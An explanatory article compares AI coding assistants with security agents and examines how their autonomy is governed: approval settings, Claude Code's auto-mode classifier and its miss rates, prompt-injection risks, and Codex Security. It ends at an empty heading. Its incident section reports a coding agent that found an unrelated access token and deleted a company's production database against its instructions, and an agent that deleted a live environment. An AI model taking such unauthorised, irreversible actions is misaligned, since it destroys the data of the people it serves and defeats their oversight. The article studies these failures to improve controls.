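# Automated security agents and coding assistants: where they differ and how their autonomy is governed

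## What separates a coding assistant from a security agent

A coding assistant suggests or writes code when a developer asks for it. A security agent is an AI system with a standing security task, such as watching a company's network for intruders. It investigates, and may act, without a request for each step. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code to generate both, and they can run on the same one. The two differ in what starts the model, which systems it can reach, and whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect.

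A security agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a coding assistant's. A bad suggestion in a code editor usually wastes a few moments, because nothing happens until the developer accepts it. A security agent that disconnects the wrong server can halt whatever depends on it. If the server belongs to a hospital, a water utility or a railway, the mistake can interrupt an essential service or injure people.

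### From code completion to standing tasks

The history of coding assistants is easier to date than that of security agents. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software code, released a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest whole lines or functions as the developer typed.

On 19 May 2025, GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of a coding agent, a coding assistant that also edits files and runs commands over many steps. A developer assigns it an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature), and the agent explores the code, makes changes and runs the project's tests on its own cloud machine. It then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025) announced the full release to all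 paid subscribers on 25 September.

According to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*, the agent can push code only to a branch, or separate line of work, that it created. Its access tokens cover only the repository it works in, and the developer who asked for a pull request cannot approve it. The narrow tokens follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a user or program only the access its task requires.

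Security agents and coding assistants developed from different tools. Security agents work in or alongside the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) traces the SOC's tools from systems that collected logs and matched them against fixed rules to "playbooks", prewritten sequences of steps that could block an internet address, isolate a machine or revoke someone's access with minimal human input. Security software was therefore acting without human approval well before language models, but it could only follow steps that someone had written in advance. Language models added the ability to read material with no fixed format and choose the next step based on it.

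Two security jobs were obvious candidates for automation. One was alert triage, which means deciding which security alerts to close and which to investigate. A global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite found that SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. (Their figures for false alarms are less reliable, varying between passages from up to 80 to up to 90 or 99 per cent.) The other was containment, which means cutting off a device, account or address to stop an attack from spreading. Attackers often move faster than analysts can contain them.

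In 2026 general coding agents began to take on security work too. On 7 April GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) announced that users could assign agents the alerts that warn a project when it relies on outside code with a known flaw. A user can assign an alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex, or to several of them at once, and compare their draft pull requests. In July GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) introduced a similar feature for flaws that scanners find in a project's own code. The agent opens a pull request only after rerunning the original scan to confirm that its fix closes the alert. In ordinary use, a person still assigns each alert.

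### Five questions for any tool

Vendors use "assistant", "agent" and "autonomous" loosely enough that the label on a product settles little. Five questions about what the tool does are more use:

1. What starts it: a person's request, or an event such as an alert?
2. What can it read?
3. What can it change?
4. Who approves the change?
5. Can someone undo the change afterwards?

The question about reading matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what an AI does by planting text in material it reads. An attacker can send such text directly to an agent that reads incoming email or bug reports from strangers.

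With a human "in the loop", a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The second arrangement depends on the answer to question five, because it fails if the supervisor notices an error too late to reverse it.

Developers often type a database password into a configuration file and save the file to a shared repository. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new secrets (passwords, keys, access tokens) in public GitHub commits (saved changes) in 2025.

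A completion tool starts when the developer types, and it reads the open file and perhaps some related code. If the developer goes back to the offending line, the tool may suggest code that fetches the password from a protected setting instead. The developer can accept or ignore the suggestion, and can delete accepted code immediately. If the developer never goes back, the tool does nothing, because events outside the editor cannot trigger it.

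A coding agent starts work when someone asks it to remove a password from the code. It can search the whole repository, change every file that contains the string, run the tests and open a pull request. A reviewer approves the change, and the team can reverse it later. But the password still works after the change. As GitGuardian explains, the fix removes the secret from the current version of the code but leaves it in earlier versions, where anyone with access to the repository can find it. A commit message announcing the removal makes it easier to find.

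Having the agent rewrite the repository's history to remove the secret is also not enough. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that copies remain in other people's clones and forks and in cached pages, and that the rewrite can't be undone once someone pushes it over the original. GitHub advises revoking or replacing the secret first, which may make the rewrite unnecessary, but an agent with access only to the repository can't do this.

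Coding agents are better placed to stop the next leak because they can scan for secrets before a commit. GitHub (2026) released a connection for this as a public preview in March 2026 and in full that May. Such scans may be useful, since GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 per cent of the commits that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. The comparison does not isolate the tool's effect, because people who use a coding agent may be building different things, and GitGuardian notes that developers decide what to accept and push.

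A security agent starts work when the leak is detected. It could check whether the password still works and search the database's logs for logins from unfamiliar places. The changes it can make are outside the repository. With the right access, it could revoke the password, issue a new one or lock the account. Whether to require a person's approval for such a step is a hard choice. GitHub's checklist for leaked secrets puts revoking or replacing the secret before updating the systems that use it, so any program that still relies on the old password may lose access to its database in between. Giving the program the new password restores the connection but doesn't recover the work lost in the meantime. Waiting for approval avoids that outage but gives whoever found the password more time to use it.

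Organisations seem to err heavily towards waiting. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. Some of them may protect nothing of value, but when leaked secrets still work years after they were found, the problem is probably not a lack of detection.

Software does not need AI to revoke a leaked secret without asking for approval. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* describes a fixed process in which a scan produces a report, a background program checks which secrets can be revoked automatically, and a revocation service passes those to the companies that issued them. GitHub also notifies issuers, who can revoke or quarantine a token immediately, according to its *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot*. This works for tokens with a known issuer, but a password that a company created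 for its own database may have no outside issuer to notify, so a person or an agent has to work out what it opens and what will break without it.

### Scales of autonomy

Researchers describe the difference between GitLab's fixed process and an agent that works out what to do as one between automation and autonomy. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) reserves "automation" for systems that execute predefined rules under substantial human control, and "autonomy" for systems that decide independently in unpredictable conditions. Other researchers have divided the range between the two into numbered levels, modeled on SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

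Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels for SOC work, from 0 to 4, and attach a formula to them:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is the degree of autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust that analysts place in the system, all between 0 and 1. The two λ's are weights. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. For example, investigating an attack through a previously unknown flaw might have complexity and risk of 0.9 and trust of 0.2. If both weights are 0.5, then A = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which falls in Level 1. If trust rises to 0.9 while complexity and risk stay the same, A rises to 0.91, which is Level 4.

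That result should worry a plant operator, because enough trust cancels any amount of risk in this formula, which has no term for whether anyone can undo the action. Trust is a weighted sum of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty, so a long run of successes on easy cases could raise it. The formula is best read as a way of setting out a judgement. The written descriptions of the levels are more useful, and they are mostly about approval.

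*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) has a six-level scale based on a different principle, which is how many of four stages a tool can carry out: planning, scanning, exploiting a weakness and mitigating it. The scale comes from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) adopts the scale for a training programme. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, an open-source framework that is also the scale's only example at Level 4.

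| Level | SOC scale (Mohsin and colleagues) | Testing scale (Mayoral-Vilches) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | No tools of any kind |
| 1 | AI ranks alerts and recommends; analysts decide | Ordinary tools; a person makes every decision |
| 2 | AI acts once an analyst approves critical steps | AI helps to plan; a person carries out the plan |
| 3 | AI acts alone on defined tasks; analysts supervise and take exceptions | AI plans, scans and exploits; a person validates and handles mitigation |
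| 4 | AI runs operations; people audit and set policy | AI covers all four stages under human oversight |
| 5 | No such level | AI handles everything in all conditions with no human; no system qualifies |

The same level number means different things on the two scales. At Level 3 on the SOC scale, software isolates infected machines by itself, while at Level 3 on the testing scale, the tool leaves mitigation to a person. The scales also define "fully autonomous" differently. Mohsin and colleagues apply the phrase to systems that people audit from time to time, whereas Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system cannot be Level 5 if there is any point at which a person can veto it.

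XBOW, an AI penetration tester, topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Its maker described it as fully autonomous, but the maker's security team reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before they were submitted. Mayoral-Vilches therefore places such tools at Level 3 or 4. On the SOC scale, a system looks more like Level 2 if a person must review every consequential output.

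Each scale also has problems of its own. The SOC scale labels Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describes analysts who supervise and step in by exception, which is a human on the loop. In the testing scale's table, Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries for all four stages. They differ only in the amount of human oversight, which has no column in the table. *CAI Fluency*, by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, gives Level 2 tools only the planning stage in its table but describes Level 2 systems running vulnerability scans in its text. A purely defensive agent, which never exploits anything, has no natural place in a scheme that counts exploitation as a step upwards.

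Better drafting would fix some of this, but not the habit of giving a whole product one autonomy score. Mohsin and colleagues' own ratings of individual tasks are evidence against that habit. They give blocking a known malicious address an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0, sorting phishing emails with human review 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an unknown flaw 0.1 to 0.3. One product may well do all three, and an average would describe none of them. Even a single action can need two settings. In their example of Level 2, software starts to isolate a machine as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst if the machine is a critical server.

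A team that grades each action separately has to ask how much harm a mistake could do, and whether someone could reverse it before the harm spreads. An agent might then be allowed to read logs and disconnect an office laptop without approval, since a technician can reconnect the laptop in minutes, but need permission to erase a mailbox. The answers change in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals. Disconnecting a pump's controller may take the same command as disconnecting the laptop, but reconnecting it does not undo what the pump did, or failed to do, in the meantime. A buyer cannot learn these differences between actions from a product's "Level 3" rating alone.

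### One model on both sides of the line

Claude Code is a coding agent that a developer can supervise step by step, with permission settings that determine which commands need approval. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced another way to start it. A routine is a saved prompt with a set of repositories and connections to other services. It runs on Anthropic's servers on a schedule, in response to a GitHub event, or when another program calls it. One use Anthropic suggests is alert triage. When a monitoring service sends an alert, Claude compares the error with recent changes to the software and drafts a fix before the on-call engineer opens the alert.

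Most of the answers to the five questions are different for such a routine. An event starts it, and no approval prompts appear during a run, according to Anthropic's documentation. What it can read and change depends on the repositories its owner selects, the network addresses it may contact and the services connected to it. By default it can push code only to branches whose names begin with "claude/", so a proposed fix still waits for a reviewer. But it can use every tool the connected services offer, including those that write data, without asking, so it can send a message or change a ticket with no human review.

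The alerts in Anthropic's example concern software errors rather than intrusions, but the routine accepts any text that the calling program sends. If an organisation sent it intrusion alerts and connected it to a system that disables user accounts, the organisation would have a security agent capable of containment, built on the same model that helps its developers write code. GitHub's autofix is also close to the line between coding assistants and security agents. A person normally assigns each alert to Copilot, but GitHub also lets a program assign them, so a short script could give Copilot the standing task of handling every new alert as it arrives.

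A stronger model should still misread fewer alerts, and a product built for SOC work may include data and instructions that a general coding agent lacks. Both affect how often the agent is right. The damage it can do when it is wrong, or when an attacker has planted instructions in an alert, depends on what it can access without approval, which an operator can inspect and restrict before the first run.

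Users must do much of the restricting themselves. Anthropic includes all of a user's connected services in a new routine unless the user removes them, which is the reverse of least privilege. The routine's actions appear under the user's name, so an investigator may struggle to tell from the records whether the person or the program acted. The user also has to open the transcript to find out whether a task succeeded, because a green mark in the list of runs means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error.

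## Approval of commands in coding agents

A coding agent can use any files, passwords and network connections available in its session, so a bad command can do damage well outside the code the agent is editing. To prevent this, the agent can ask the developer for approval before it runs anything risky. In 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic both gave developers the option of having a second AI model make that decision instead. Anthropic added the option after finding that developers approved almost everything.

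### From request to record

The language model inside a coding agent outputs a request that names a tool, such as the terminal, and gives the exact input for it. The program around the model then either carries out the request or blocks it.

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, first checks the commands an agent requests against fixed rules. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common commands that only read data run automatically by default, while risky ones such as deletions need approval. For example, an agent fixing a failing test would need approval to delete a folder of old test results. Developers can add their own rules. A line that chains several commands together runs automatically only if the rules allow every command in it.

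No rule allows the deletion, so VS Code shows the developer the exact command in a dialog. The developer can approve it, or skip it and tell the agent what to do instead. According to Microsoft's *Your first agent session*, the developer can approve that command alone, any command that starts the same way, or every terminal command, and can make the approval last for the session, for the project or permanently. A developer who permanently approves every terminal command will see few further prompts. By June 2026 GitHub (2026) had added an experimental feature that puts an AI-generated risk level and a short explanation in the dialog.

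The approved command then runs, ideally inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, approving a command does not loosen these limits, so a careless approval does less harm than it would without them. But the sandbox for Copilot sessions allows outbound network traffic by default and does not cover every tool the agent has.

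Finally, the chat panel lists the action. Developers can attach hooks, small programs that inspect or record what the agent does, though Microsoft warns against treating a hook as a complete audit trail. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, and in auto mode it stops the agent from writing to its own session transcripts by default. A good record helps a team work out what happened, but neither the record nor stopping the agent can undo a command that has finished.

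### VS Code's three settings and Claude Code's auto mode

Microsoft released VS Code 1.111 on 9 March 2026 with three permission levels for developers to choose from (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). Default Approvals is the process described above. Bypass Approvals runs every request without asking and retries after errors, but the agent still stops when it needs an answer to a question. With Autopilot, the agent also answers those questions itself and continues until it judges the task complete. GitHub (2026) described Autopilot sessions as "fully autonomous". Neither Bypass Approvals nor Autopilot replaces the developer's approval with another check, although a sandbox still applies if the developer has turned one on.

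Claude Code's auto mode also removes most prompts, but a second model, the classifier, takes over the checking. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the developer has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular commands. It then allows most read-only actions, along with edits to files in the project folder, which the developer can inspect and reverse later. Nearly everything else, including most terminal commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because commands under such a rule would never reach the classifier.

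According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with written reasoning, and usually allows the action. Both stages receive the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate scan checks incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

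The hardest judgement is whether the developer has agreed to an action. Under Anthropic's rule, developers have authorised what they asked for, but nothing the agent chose itself. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The default rules also block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and searches through stored credentials for one that works. Developers can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

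When a command is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

Microsoft has since added a similar check. By November 2026, the VS Code menu offered Manual permissions, Assisted permissions and Allow all, and Autopilot had become a separate mode. Under Assisted permissions, a model assesses each request and approves those it rates low-risk. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates the general release of Assisted permissions to 28 October. It differs from auto mode mainly in what happens after a refusal, as the table shows.

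| Setting | Who checks a command that no rule settles | After a refusal | When the agent has a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Default Approvals | The developer | The developer redirects the agent | It waits |
| VS Code, Bypass Approvals | Nobody | Does not arise | It waits |
| VS Code, Autopilot | Nobody | Does not arise | It answers for itself |
| VS Code, Assisted permissions | A model | The developer decides | It waits |
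| Claude Code, auto mode | A model | The agent tries another way; the developer decides after repeated blocks | It usually carries on |

Employers can limit developers' choice of approval settings. In June 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could stop developers from skipping approval prompts (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*). Anthropic lets administrators turn auto mode off.

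### How often the automatic check errs

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article. The company tested how well the classifier would decide in their place, using three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out of the company.

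The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, which would have made auto mode nearly as tiresome as the approval prompts. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent for real actions and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent for synthetic ones.

The 17 per cent is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone noticed afterwards, so it leaves out any danger that everyone overlooked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial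 improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

Few people seem to read approval prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

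Combining the two checks would have helped very little. Auto mode alone let through 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so 110 would have passed both checks. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Developers guarding their own data would probably do better, but to match auto mode they would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

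Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions are not typical, and developers who choose auto mode may be doing different work.

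The company also had outsiders attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the models themselves deserve most of the credit. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a better guide to what an automatic reviewer adds. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access, and 5.83 per cent of the time when a reviewer checked its requests. (OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.)

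On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, and later extended the default to other customers. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Approval by habit and by the thousand

A person who approves nearly every command provides little protection, and many developers remove the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. An organisation may therefore be less protected than its policy suggests, because the human check described in the policy has largely stopped.

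Approving each command is impractical when many agents are running, however attentive the people are. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code for one Amazon product. If 1,000 agents each asked for approval once every ten minutes, they would produce 6,000 prompts an hour. A person spending ten seconds on each could answer 360 an hour, so the company would need 17 people doing nothing else. Each would see far more than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped noticing danger. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that will soon run thousands of agents.

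One option is to keep human approval but ask for it much less often, mainly before irreversible actions. If 1 per cent of those 6,000 requests needed a person, one reviewer could spend a minute on each. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

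*Balancing speed and safety*, a framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides controls into those that apply while the agent writes code and those that apply before the code reaches production. At both points, fixed checks first look for problems that a rule can express, such as a password in the code. A second model then looks for problems the rules miss, such as changes that nobody requested. AWS advises against using the same model that wrote the code, since two sessions of one model can miss the same problems.

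AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions, a subject also covered in government guidance from May 2026. AWS also recommends that a person approve most pull requests, with a lighter review for routine changes and a second reviewer for security-sensitive ones. One approval comes after the security scans and another before deployment, and AWS's deployment service logs each decision with the reviewer's identity. AWS warns that sending every change to a person causes "consent fatigue". It treats even well-placed human review as a secondary control, because reviewers miss things.

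The framework also limits what an agent can do if every reviewer fails. Each connected tool should have its own credential with narrow permissions instead of using the developer's, and teams should avoid settings that approve all tool requests in advance. Two production losses show why these limits matter.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

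The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held production data.

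The token's permissions made the loss possible. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway did not limit tokens by operation or environment, so this one could also delete production storage. Crane writes that PocketOS received no warning of this when it created the token. Railway's interface required no confirmation for the deletion, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the same request destroyed them.

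Crane does not mention whether Cursor's settings required approval for terminal commands. Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written instructions against destructive actions, but it deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that the token system and the hosting company's interface have to enforce the limits. This seems right, and it does not depend on the most quoted part of the story, the agent's written explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, since a model's later account of its own behaviour can be wrong.

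Requiring approval for irreversible actions would have covered this command but might not have stopped it. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held production data, so a developer who thought the task was confined to staging could easily have approved it. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The name would help only if it made clear what the volume contained.

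Auto mode's default rules cover both the agent's search for another credential and its deletion of a stored resource it had not created. But a company that buys access to a model does not get the model maker's approval system with it. Auto mode is part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was running an Anthropic model in another company's tool.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. The Verge reported that the lost data was eventually recoverable. Railway also changed its system to delay deletions, according to *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* from the news aggregator Particle.news. A delay gives someone time to cancel a deletion that was approved by mistake or never approved.

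### Kiro and the AWS outage

The other loss is disputed. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer cost calculator was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them, a senior Amazon employee, said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

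Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the event was brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China, and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, which Amazon told it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". In the rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

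The rebuttal does not address the claim that Kiro deleted the environment, but it identifies a misconfigured role as the fault (a role is the set of rights under which someone works in AWS's systems). In a statement reported by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. That default would have offered little protection if, as the newspaper's source said, the engineers let the agent work without intervening.

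As Amazon said, an engineer using the same role could have caused the same outage by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon said only that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If it does, a colleague would review the agent's access before it touched a live system, which avoids repeated approval prompts. But the colleague would not know which commands the agent would later run, so the breadth of the permissions in the agent's role matters as much as the review.

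## Codex Security and agents that propose patches

Codex Security is an OpenAI security agent that also writes code. It searches a repository for exploitable vulnerabilities, tests whether they are real and drafts patches. A patch has no effect until a person turns it into a pull request and the project accepts it. People therefore approve a finished patch instead of dozens of commands, which avoids the constant prompts that developers stop reading. But a patch takes much longer to judge than a command, and agents can now produce patches and vulnerability reports faster than people can check them.

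### From Aardvark to Daybreak

OpenAI announced its security agent in October 2025 as Aardvark and opened it to invited testers. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an "autonomous agent" built on GPT-5 that had run for several months on the company's own code and that of partners. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and built it into Codex, its coding agent. Paying ChatGPT customers could use it free for the first month, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*.

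The agent is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. In June 2026 the company expanded Daybreak with an updated Codex Security plugin, the full release of its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Daybreak has several levels of access. Customers of the cloud version of Codex Security get Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI restricts the highest level, Daybreak Red, to approved defenders who need to test working attacks.

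OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* still describes the agent as a research preview. Customers pay by the amount of text the model processes, and scanning pauses when their funding runs out, so a team that relies on the agent for continuous scanning needs to track its spending as well as the findings.

### From threat model to pull request

Suppose a water company connects the code for its customer website to Codex Security, and a developer has just added a page for downloading bills. The page checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the bill belongs to them. Any logged-in customer can therefore read another customer's bill by changing the number in the web address.

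Codex Security starts by writing a threat model, a summary of where an attacker could get in, what the system trusts and which parts of the code are risky. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the agent has its language model describe the code's structure and entry points, then runs more specialised tools and merges the results. The water company can correct the summary, for example to note that bills contain bank details. These corrections matter because the code alone may not reveal how the company runs the site, and a mistake in the summary can skew every later scan.

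The agent then compares each new commit with the rest of the repository and the threat model, and should detect the missing check. When a customer first connects a repository, the agent also searches the project's history, which can take several days if the repository is large. It scans commits after developers have merged them, so the faulty page may already be live.

The agent then tries to validate the finding by triggering the flaw in a temporary container, a sandbox that the system destroys afterwards. In this case, it could create two test accounts and use one to fetch the other's bill. If the attack works, the agent saves the commands and their output as evidence and marks the finding as validated. If the attack fails, the finding stays on the list as unvalidated, with a log of what the agent tried. The flaw may still be real, since the container may lack a database that the live site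 uses.

Finally, Codex writes a small patch that adds the missing check, and the security agent scans the patch for problems. OpenAI does not let the agent apply it.

| Stage | What the agent does without a further request | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Reads the repository and writes the summary | Connects the repository and sets up the scan; may correct the summary |
| Commit scanning | Looks for flaws in the history and in new commits | Nothing |
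| Validation | Attacks the suspected flaw in a container | May supply a more realistic test environment |
| Patch | Drafts a fix where it can | Nothing |
| Pull request | Nothing | Must read the patch and decide whether to submit it |
| Merge | Nothing | Must review and accept it under the project's usual rules |

In ordinary use, the agent can read the whole repository but cannot change anything outside its container. The team can reverse a bad patch by restoring the old code, though that also restores the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

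The container offers less protection against prompt injection than against a runaway command. In an open-source project, a stranger could plant instructions for the agent in a code comment. The container limits what those instructions can make the agent do during the scan, but the patch leaves the container, and a reviewer has to catch anything in it that shouldn't be there.

OpenAI recommends that customers review these pull requests with its own Codex Code Review, as well as their normal process, to catch patches that break something else. That may help, but OpenAI's models would then both write and review the patches, and if the same model does both, AWS's warning about shared blind spots applies.

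Two rival products also rely on people to approve their patches. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, launched a few weeks before OpenAI renamed Aardvark, scans a codebase and suggests patches, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic said at the launch that the tool would apply nothing without a developer's approval. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025. By then the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and Google's researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it.

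The three companies differ more in who does the first review. Google's own researchers rejected CodeMender's bad patches before any project saw them. Codex Security sends its findings directly to customers, who have to filter out the bad ones themselves.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92 per cent of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. This figure does not measure false alarms, and OpenAI did not give the number of repositories or flaws.

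Real code may be harder than the test, because the model could have read about a well-known flaw during its training, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that has survived years of expert review. But OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5, and its models have improved a great deal since.

According to the March announcement, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside testers' repositories over 30 days and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about one critical finding per 1,500 commits. This rate does not show how many findings were false, though OpenAI presents it as a sign that the agent spares reviewers from noise. The agent assigned the severity ratings itself, and OpenAI does not say how many of the findings passed validation.

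The company says that false positives fell by more than half during the beta, and findings with overstated severity by more than 90 per cent. Buyers can't know what to expect from either figure without a starting point. If the false positive rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, reviewers would still have far more false positives to dismiss than if it fell from 10 to 5.

The best outside confirmation comes from CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. By March, flaws the agent had found in open-source projects had received 14 CVEs, two of them for flaws that someone else had also reported. The affected software is widely used and includes GnuTLS, which encrypts network connections. But these flaws come from a separate effort to scan projects that OpenAI relies on, so dividing 14 by 792 does not give a success rate.

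OpenAI's two announcements give no figures for flaws the agent missed in real code, findings customers dismissed, or patches they rejected or later had to undo. The share of patches accepted matters most for an agent that only proposes them, and Patch the Planet provides rough evidence of it. Its engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), and OpenAI reported that projects had merged "dozens" of patches. But security engineers had checked the findings first, so the result doesn't show how maintainers, the people who run such projects, would receive the agent's unfiltered work.

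### The PHP flaws of autumn 2026

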